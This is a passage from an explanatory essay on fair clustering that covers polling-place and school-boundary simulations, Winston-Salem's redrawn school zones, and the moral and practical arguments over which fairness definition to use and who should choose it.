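The average distance fell for every racial category in both states. In Glades County, Florida, the gap between the groups with the longest and shortest median distances fell from 6.26 miles to 1.21. Abbasi and colleagues cite research in which differences as small as those in the table affected turnout, so shorter trips could plausibly lead more people to vote. But this was a simulation and did not measure turnout.

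The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fairness rule. Its main comparison is with the actual 2020 sites, which election officials had to choose for many reasons besides distance. An ordinary k-median plan might also have shortened everyone's trip. The researchers did compare ordinary and equal-cost clustering on 5,000 voters, but only to check that sampling worked.

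The middle column of the table is harder to interpret because white voters in Florida travelled farthest in miles but were the best-served group relative to the distance to their nearest school or library. Abbasi and colleagues prefer this ratio because a mile may be a long way in a city but not in the countryside. They also warn that the ratio could hide a disadvantage for people who live far from schools and libraries as well as polling places.

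Their algorithm nevertheless minimised the largest average in miles, so in Florida it was working mainly to shorten White voters' trips. An algorithm that minimised the largest average ratio would have put other groups first. The plan still did well on the ratio, with a median of 1 for every group in both states. The algorithm could put polling places in the schools and libraries themselves, which helps explain this result.

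Voting takes waiting time as well as travel time, so a second version of the algorithm limited crowding by capping the number of voters at each site and splitting any cluster that exceeded the cap. With a cap 50% above the average number of voters per site, Florida would need 690 extra sites and North Carolina 432. Judging by that average, this is roughly a fifth more than they had. With a cap 10% above the average, they would need 1,472 and 915 extra sites.

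Proportional mixing would have produced a very different map. Florida's voters in the study were about 60% White, 17% Hispanic and 14% Black, and matching those shares at every polling place would send many people past their nearest one. The best argument for mixing is that if no polling place served mainly Black voters, an under-equipped site would delay every group. In the 2016 election, according to research that Abbasi and colleagues cite, voters in predominantly Black neighbourhoods waited 29% longer than those in White ones. Equal-cost clustering does not guard against such a gap, and the cap on voters assumes that all sites work equally fast. But adding staff and voting machines where the queues are longest would be a more direct remedy than sending voters across town.

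The researchers themselves chose the equal-cost rule. They ignored existing precinct boundaries and measured distance in straight lines, so an election office could not adopt the plan unchanged. They suggest that universal voting by mail might improve access more than any choice of polling sites.

### How far school boundaries could go

School boundaries are a more natural use for mixing, since pupils share a building for years. Gillani and colleagues simulated boundary changes in 98 US districts, keeping schools where they were and reassigning small areas between them. Their method resembles proportional mixing under a cost cap, with a separate limit on each family's travel time.

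Their main result, a median fall of 14% in segregation, was modest in absolute terms. They measured how much higher the White share is in the average White pupil's school than in the average non-White pupil's. In the median district, this difference fell from about 15 percentage points to about 13. Most US school segregation arises between districts, and redrawing boundaries within a district cannot change that part.

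They then loosened the limits to see what was preventing further progress.

| Largest increase in any family's travel time | Must zones stay connected? | Median fall in segregation | Pupils who change school | Average change in their travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 14% | About 20% | Slightly shorter |
| 100% | Yes | Nearly 20% | Nearly 30% | Slightly longer |
| 50% | No | 35% | Nearly 45% | Half a minute longer |
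| 200% | No | Over 50% | Over 70% | Nearly 3 minutes longer |

Allowing disconnected school zones reduced segregation far more than allowing longer trips. State law does not require zones to be connected, but families often find a detached piece hard to accept. None of the fairness definitions includes this preference for connected zones.

*Merging public elementary schools to reduce racial/ethnic segregation (2025)* explores another approach, in which two neighbouring schools share one zone and each teaches different grades. If two schools of equal size have 20% and 80% Red pupils, both could end up with about 50%.

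The researchers chose to balance White and non-White pupils. A different grouping could have led to different boundaries. In some districts, White and Asian pupils tend to attend the same schools, separately from Black and Hispanic pupils. A school there could have the right share of White pupils and still have very few Black pupils.

The researchers also assumed in the simulation that families would attend the schools the algorithm assigned. Some would move house or choose another school, and the researchers acknowledge that this could undo part of the gain.

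### A new map in Winston-Salem

Gillani told Education Week (2023) that only about 15% of school districts redraw their boundaries in a given year. Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools in North Carolina has redrawn boundaries that were about 30 years old. WFDD (2024), a local radio station, reported that officials there found only 24 schools had a balanced range of incomes and nearly 70% were socioeconomically segregated.

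The district won a federal grant of almost $950,000 to revise its boundaries and worked with Gillani and other researchers. Guan, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries*. Two district officials co-wrote the paper, so it is not an outside evaluation.

The district chose to balance schools by socioeconomic status, partly because balancing by race is legally risky. The researchers had no data on individual families' incomes, so they classified pupils by neighbourhood. Their first index classed about 40% of pupils as lower status, but it missed some poor rural areas with many White families. After discussing this with the district, they widened the definition to cover about half the pupils.

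The rule itself was a loose form of proportional mixing. For the group $h$ of lower-status pupils, the algorithm tried to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\max\left\{\left|\frac{|C_i^h|}{|C_i|}-r_h\right|,\ 0.15\right\},$$

where $C_i$ is the set of pupils zoned for school $i$, $r_h$ is the group's share of all pupils at that level, and $w_i$ is a weight. The 0.15 means that the algorithm gains nothing by improving a school already within 15 percentage points of the district's share. With $r_h$ at about 50%, any school between 35% and 65% is close enough. Schools outside this range could not move any farther from the district's share. The margin follows the example of court-ordered desegregation plans.

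The full objective also rewarded shorter drives, compact zones and keeping classmates together when they change schools. No pupil's drive could more than double. Guan and colleagues ran the algorithm with each goal alone and then with all of them, so their results show what choosing different goals would have changed.

The first number in each cell of the table is dissimilarity, and the second is the average drive. Dissimilarity measures segregation between lower-status and other pupils, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For comparison, the unconstrained clinic plan scores 0.5, the plan with a clinic at km 10 scores 1, and the mixed plan scores 0.

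| Boundaries | Elementary schools | Middle schools | High schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.62; 2.20 miles | 0.57; 3.35 miles | 0.41; 4.03 miles |
| Shortest drives only | 0.59; 2.05 miles | 0.56; 3.04 miles | 0.53; 3.75 miles |
| Integration only | 0.54; 2.16 miles | 0.41; 3.40 miles | 0.36; 4.12 miles |
| All goals, with survey weights | 0.57; 2.12 miles | 0.53; 3.08 miles | 0.41; 3.94 miles |

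The integration plan changes the average drive by about 2% or less at every school level compared with the existing boundaries. Compared with the plan for the shortest drives, it lengthens the average drive by 5% for elementary schools, 12% for middle schools and 10% for high schools. This is a rough estimate of how much fairness lengthens drives in a real district. It may be too high, because the integration plan was not designed to shorten drives, and the solver ran out of time before it could prove that either plan was the best.

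Equal-cost clustering, the polling-place rule, would probably have produced something close to the second row. Because the schools were already built, the rule would have sent pupils to their nearest school, except where that school was full. High schools would then have become more segregated, with dissimilarity rising from 0.41 to 0.53, which would have defeated one of the district's two main aims.

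The grant and the district set the main goals, and a committee of board members and community leaders chose which draft maps to publish. The researchers also used a survey of more than 8,000 people to weight the goals for each school, but the weights made almost no difference to the results. People at schools with many lower-status pupils often wanted integration most, but many of these schools are close together in the city centre, so redrawing the boundaries between them changes little.

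The algorithm produced first drafts, which the district then revised. Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools' *Board of Education Wrap-Up* from late 2025 says that more than 18,200 people had given feedback. In May 2026 the board approved the final map six to three. Diaz (2026), in *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year*, reports that some members doubted the district could manage the change during a financial crisis. The official leading the project replied that the district was wasting money on extra bus routes and drivers under the old boundaries.

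The new map moves 11.7% of pupils' addresses into different zones. Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools expects it to save an average of 1.19 miles per bus route and improve socioeconomic diversity by 5.1%. If that means a 5.1% fall in dissimilarity, the elementary figure would drop from 0.62 to about 0.59.

The actual change may be smaller than these forecasts suggest, because they count the pupils zoned for each school and about a third of pupils attend a different one. Families whose zone changes can also stay at their current school if they provide transport, and *WS/FCS boundary notices bring school and transportation decisions for families* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that they had until 1 November to decide. Better-off families are probably more able to drive their children, so this option could reduce the integration the map was meant to achieve. Seven new school board members are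 also due to take office in December, according to *Major turnover in store for WS/FCS school board* (Diaz, 2026).

### Why there are so few other cases

Documented uses outside voting and schools are scarce. Dickerson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of papers on fair clustering had not demonstrated a thorough, practical application. Some later work comes close to doing so. Gupta and colleagues compared possible pharmacy sites, and another team designed school zones for San Francisco, though the city is now moving away from zones. Google sorted real users into advertising cohorts, but without a fairness rule.

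Companies may have used these methods without publishing the results. A bank that balanced its customer segments by race, for example, would have legal reasons not to disclose it. This makes it hard to say how rare such uses are, but outsiders cannot learn from unpublished uses whether the methods help.

Dickerson and colleagues want researchers to build datasets from real cases and document how the data were collected and what uses they suit. Schools and hospitals could supply the data but would have to protect people's privacy. One common method, differential privacy, adds random noise to the results, which matters little with a million records but a great deal with a few hundred. On the clinic road, an error of two could change a count of three Red households to one or five, making the published data useless for judging whether the clinics serve those households fairly.

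## Whether any definition can be right in general, and who should choose

Fairness definitions have so few documented uses that a planner can't choose one by looking up which has worked best. Some researchers doubt that a best one exists. In the closing statement of *Probabilistic Fair Clustering*, Esmaeili and colleagues call deciding on a definition "an inherently morally-laden, application-specific decision". They present algorithms for one rule, proportional mixing, but decline to say when it is the right rule. They think technicians like themselves should share that judgement with policymakers and other stakeholders.

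They do not argue for the claim at length, but a fuller argument would have four steps.

1. The definitions protect different goods, such as short trips or an equal chance of a loan offer.
2. These goods can conflict, so a planner sometimes has to give up some of one to get more of another.
3. How much each good matters depends on what the clusters are for.
4. Therefore no formula can settle which definition to use.

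### Moral theories behind the definitions

Most of the definitions resemble a moral theory. K-median is utilitarian, and equal-cost clustering applies Rawls's concern for the worst off to groups. Deepak P connects proportional mixing with luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of things they did not choose, such as their race. Deepak P also describes entitlement as a kind of collective desert, because enough people living close together deserve their own centre.

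These matches are loose. Choosing a moral theory does not settle which definition to use, because the answer can depend on facts that are not in the data. In the clinic example, a luck egalitarian would ask why the three Red households live at km 10. If landlords at km 0 and km 4 refused to rent to them, their long trip is bad luck, and the obvious remedy is a clinic nearby. Equal-cost clustering would provide one, while proportional mixing would lengthen their average trip. If the households moved to km 10 for the cheap land, knowing that it had no clinic, a luck egalitarian would see less reason to help them.

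The line between luck and choice is also hard to draw. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) describes the objection that some chosen disadvantages deserve compensation too, as when somebody gives up paid work to care for a relative. Deepak P gives the example of a job applicant whose career break followed the failure of a start-up. The applicant took a risk, but an employer should probably not count the failure heavily against them. Balancing every cluster by sex would not help this applicant.

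Deepak P complains that research on fair clustering has mostly ignored two other principles, need and individual desert. A government might want to give credit to a candidate from a poor region who has shown exceptional interest in a trade despite having few facilities. An algorithm could do this only if somebody decided which facts in an application indicate desert.

Need is no easier to measure. Jacobs and Wallach discuss US models that select patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment will cost. Patients with poor access to care cost less to treat than equally sick patients with good access, and this affected Black patients most. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Even if everyone had agreed to give priority to need, the rule would have failed here because predicted cost was a poor measure of need.

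### What the formulas leave out

Jacobs and Wallach suggest checking, among other things, whether a measure covers what people mean by fairness (content validity) and what happens once people start using it (consequential validity).

Clustering definitions have trouble with the first check because they depend only on the result. Suppose two health services each open clinics at km 0 and km 4. One held public hearings, considered km 10 and explained why it rejected that site. The other never considered km 10 because its director dislikes Red residents. Every clustering definition gives the two plans the same score, but most people would say the second service treated Red residents unfairly. Such cases can also differ in law, because legal judgments depend on how somebody reached a decision as well as on the result, as Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness and Abstraction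 in Sociotechnical Systems*.

The second check matters because people respond to being measured. Jacobs and Wallach describe school districts that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Schools manipulated the scores, and teachers taught to the test. A health service that had to report the mix at each clinic would face a similar temptation. It could make the figures look much better by reassigning one Red household from the clinic at km 4 to the one at km 0, but that household would then travel 4 km farther.

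Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, offer an explanation for why a reasonable ideal can produce a poor rule. Many fairness formulas measure how far the world is from patterns we might expect in a just one. In a just world, Red and Blue households might live side by side along the road, and both clinics would have a mix of patients without anyone planning it. Forcing the same mix on the existing road reproduces the pattern without the conditions that made it desirable.

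Planners still have reason to measure, because a health service with no figures could neglect the Red households without anyone noticing. Jacobs and Wallach ask people who use a measure to state which understanding of fairness it represents, so that others can dispute the choice openly.

### Why a rule may suit one use and not another

Binns draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different "spheres" of life have different standards of justice. Most people accept a test for a job but would object to one for voting, even if everybody had the same opportunity to take it. At airports, a society might want to search every group at the same rate for the sake of solidarity, even if a predictive system found real differences between the groups. By the same reasoning, a rule that suits polling places might not suit mortgage offers.

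In *An Overview of Fairness in Clustering*, Chhabra, Masalkovaitė and Mohapatra (2021) argue that entitlement suits some tasks better than balance. Their example is much like the earlier one of parks for a city and ten villages. The complaint there is that many people share too few parks, and balance can't measure this because it only compares protected groups.

Selbst and colleagues warn against the "portability trap" of moving a fairness method from one setting to another. Programmers value code they can reuse, and the same clustering method can run on loan records or hospital records. But a method often relies on assumptions, such as that the groups are alike in every way relevant to the task. That may be reasonable for an employer deciding who sees a job advert, but it is false for patients if a drug harms women more often than men. Even two courts may have such different concerns that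 a system designed for one does not suit the other.

The paper uses the 2014 formula for disparate impact, which many clustering papers rely on, as an example of a definition that oversimplifies the law. Two of the paper's authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, helped write that formula.

These examples support the third step of the argument. If the importance of each good depends on the use, no definition is right for every use. But a definition could still be right for a particular use, and the choice need not be a matter of taste. Similarly, a doctor can't name the best drug without knowing the illness, but some drugs are clearly better than others once the illness is known. The second step is also limited, because the tests on census records suggest that nearly the same clusters sometimes satisfy two different definitions. In those cases, the planner's choice between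 them makes little difference.

### The case for a default

Leaving the choice open lets decision-makers pick whichever definition suits them. Each of the three main plans for the clinics is fair by some definition, so a health service could decide where it wanted the clinics and then announce the definition that its plan met.

An organisation can easily defend itself by using a different measure of fairness, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. COMPAS is a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach recount that journalists found it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Each side was using a recognised definition of fairness. Researchers who study fair clustering have a similar freedom. Chhabra and colleagues found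 that these researchers usually chose their comparisons selectively and had no agreed measures.

Common tests would also help people who want to do better but don't know where to start. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products at ten companies and surveyed 267 more. In the survey, 36% said their team did not prioritise fairness at all. Among those asked about measurement, only 23% rated the statement that their team had fairness metrics as very or extremely accurate. One interviewee wanted a checklist like the one the team already used for accuracy.

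However, teams that compared their experiences found that each problem had complications that made a single general test difficult. One interviewee said that tests of essay-marking software should perhaps compare native speakers with other writers, not only the usual ethnic groups. Most of these people wanted a standard for their own kind of product. Dickerson and colleagues likewise ask for clustering standards that cover, for instance, when to prefer group fairness to individual fairness. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) tries to provide such guidance for machine learning in general, using different philosophical accounts of equal opportunity to decide which notion of fairness fits which context.

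People who disagree about justice can still agree that some choices are wrong. Balancing diabetes patients by sex can hide a dangerous reaction to a drug, and whether the household next to a clinic is Red doesn't change how far anyone travels. These objections refute the view that all definitions are equally good, but Esmaeili and colleagues did not claim that. Their claims are compatible with having a default definition for each kind of use. For example, election offices could compare groups' travel distances unless they gave a public reason for using another measure.

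Such defaults would need regular review. Selbst and colleagues point out that ideas of fairness change through politics and that fixing one in code favors one side. A planner could announce a definition before seeing any plans and later publish the chosen plan's results under the other definitions too. This would make it harder to choose a definition because it makes a plan look good. But people often don't know how much they value mixing until they see how far it would make them travel. A planner who changes the definition for that reason should say so.

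### Whether people understand the choice

Involving the public is of limited use if people do not understand what they are choosing. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested this with two online surveys, mostly about hiring. The first explained demographic parity, which requires an employer to make offers to the same fraction of male and female applicants. This is close to mixing the people who receive each outcome. The 147 participants answered 6.2 of nine questions correctly on average. Seven of the nine had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would get three or four of those right.

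The second survey gave each of 349 people one of four rules. The average score was 53% after the researchers dropped questions that did not work well. People with a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. The hardest rule required employers to turn down the same fraction of qualified men and qualified women. People's scores had no relation to how well they thought they understood their rule.

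People who understood a rule less well also objected to it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with the rule scored 7.02 on average for comprehension, compared with 5.50 for those who agreed. The link was weak in the second survey. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may also see its trade-offs. Whatever the reason, a health service should not take residents' approval of a rule at a public meeting as proof that they understand it.

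People may be better at identifying a disadvantaged group than at understanding the measures of that disadvantage. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing how a system suggested vacancies to 10,000 invented candidates. The researchers had built biases into the data, so they knew the right answers. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. But the median score across participants on questions about the dashboard and its measures was only 43.2% after using it, up from 39.6% before. The staff did no better than the job seekers.

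People without technical training also want more than a choice between experts' formulas. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people to decide how to judge the fairness of a credit-rating system. The participants wanted to protect many characteristics besides those covered by law, and they matched different measures to different characteristics, whereas experts often use one measure for all of them. Their limits on unfairness varied but were stricter than usual practice, which often accepts a ratio of 80% between groups. They would probably reject the tolerance of 0.2 common in clustering tests, which allows a ratio as low as 64%.

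*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) also looked at fairness in credit ratings. Its 18 participants first described fairness in their own words, then used a prototype to turn their ideas into measures by adopting existing measures, combining them or inventing new ones.

These studies were small or took place online, and none involved clustering or a real decision. Clustering rules may be harder to grasp than hiring rules, but their consequences can be easier to show. Most residents could compare two maps showing each household's trip to a clinic, even if they did not understand the fairness definition used to draw either one.

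### Who should decide

If the affected people choose by vote, somebody still has to make a moral decision about how to count the votes. Suppose the fifteen households vote on whether to move the clinic at km 4 to km 10, and each cares only about its own trip. The six Blue households at km 4 vote against, the three Red households vote in favour, and the six Blue households at km 0 have no reason to vote. The proposal loses six to three, although it would save each Red household 6 km and add only 4 km to each opposing household's trip. If each group had a single vote instead, the result would be a tie. Choosing between these two ways of counting raises the same question about groups and individuals as choosing a fairness definition does.

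People do not always vote selfishly, and some Blue households might change their minds after hearing what the trip is like for an older neighbour. But a small minority needs more protection than the chance to speak, such as a limit on how far anyone has to travel.

The shared responsibility that Esmaeili and colleagues describe works best if each party does a different job. Technicians can calculate that exact mixing adds 12 km to total road travel, and residents can explain what a longer trip or a separate clinic would mean for them. Elected officials can then decide and answer for the decision. Winston-Salem came close to this when it redrew its school boundaries.

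### Questions for a decision-maker

Whoever makes the choice would have to answer a few questions about the use.

1. Will anybody make decisions about people from the clusters? If an analyst only wants to find patterns, unconstrained clustering is usually the best start. Equal-cost clustering is better if the centres need to describe every group about equally well.
2. Will everyone in a cluster receive the same treatment, and is it still unclear what that will be? This favours proportional mixing. If the planner already knows what each cluster will receive, mixing the people who receive each outcome is enough.
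3. Is distance from the centre the main burden? This favours equal-cost clustering. The planner must also decide whether to count a scattered group's whole distance or only the part that better sites could remove.
4. Will people see the centres, or will the centres speak for other people? This favours centre representation.
5. Should a claim to a centre depend on how many people share it, whatever group they belong to? This favours entitlement, or the neighbourhood condition if each person should have a claim of their own. Both work without group labels, but neither protects a small, isolated minority.
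6. Do people care about both distance and what a cluster brings, and can they say how much of one they would give up for the other? This favours welfare-centric clustering. If they can't say, the planner can show them a few plans that make different trade-offs.
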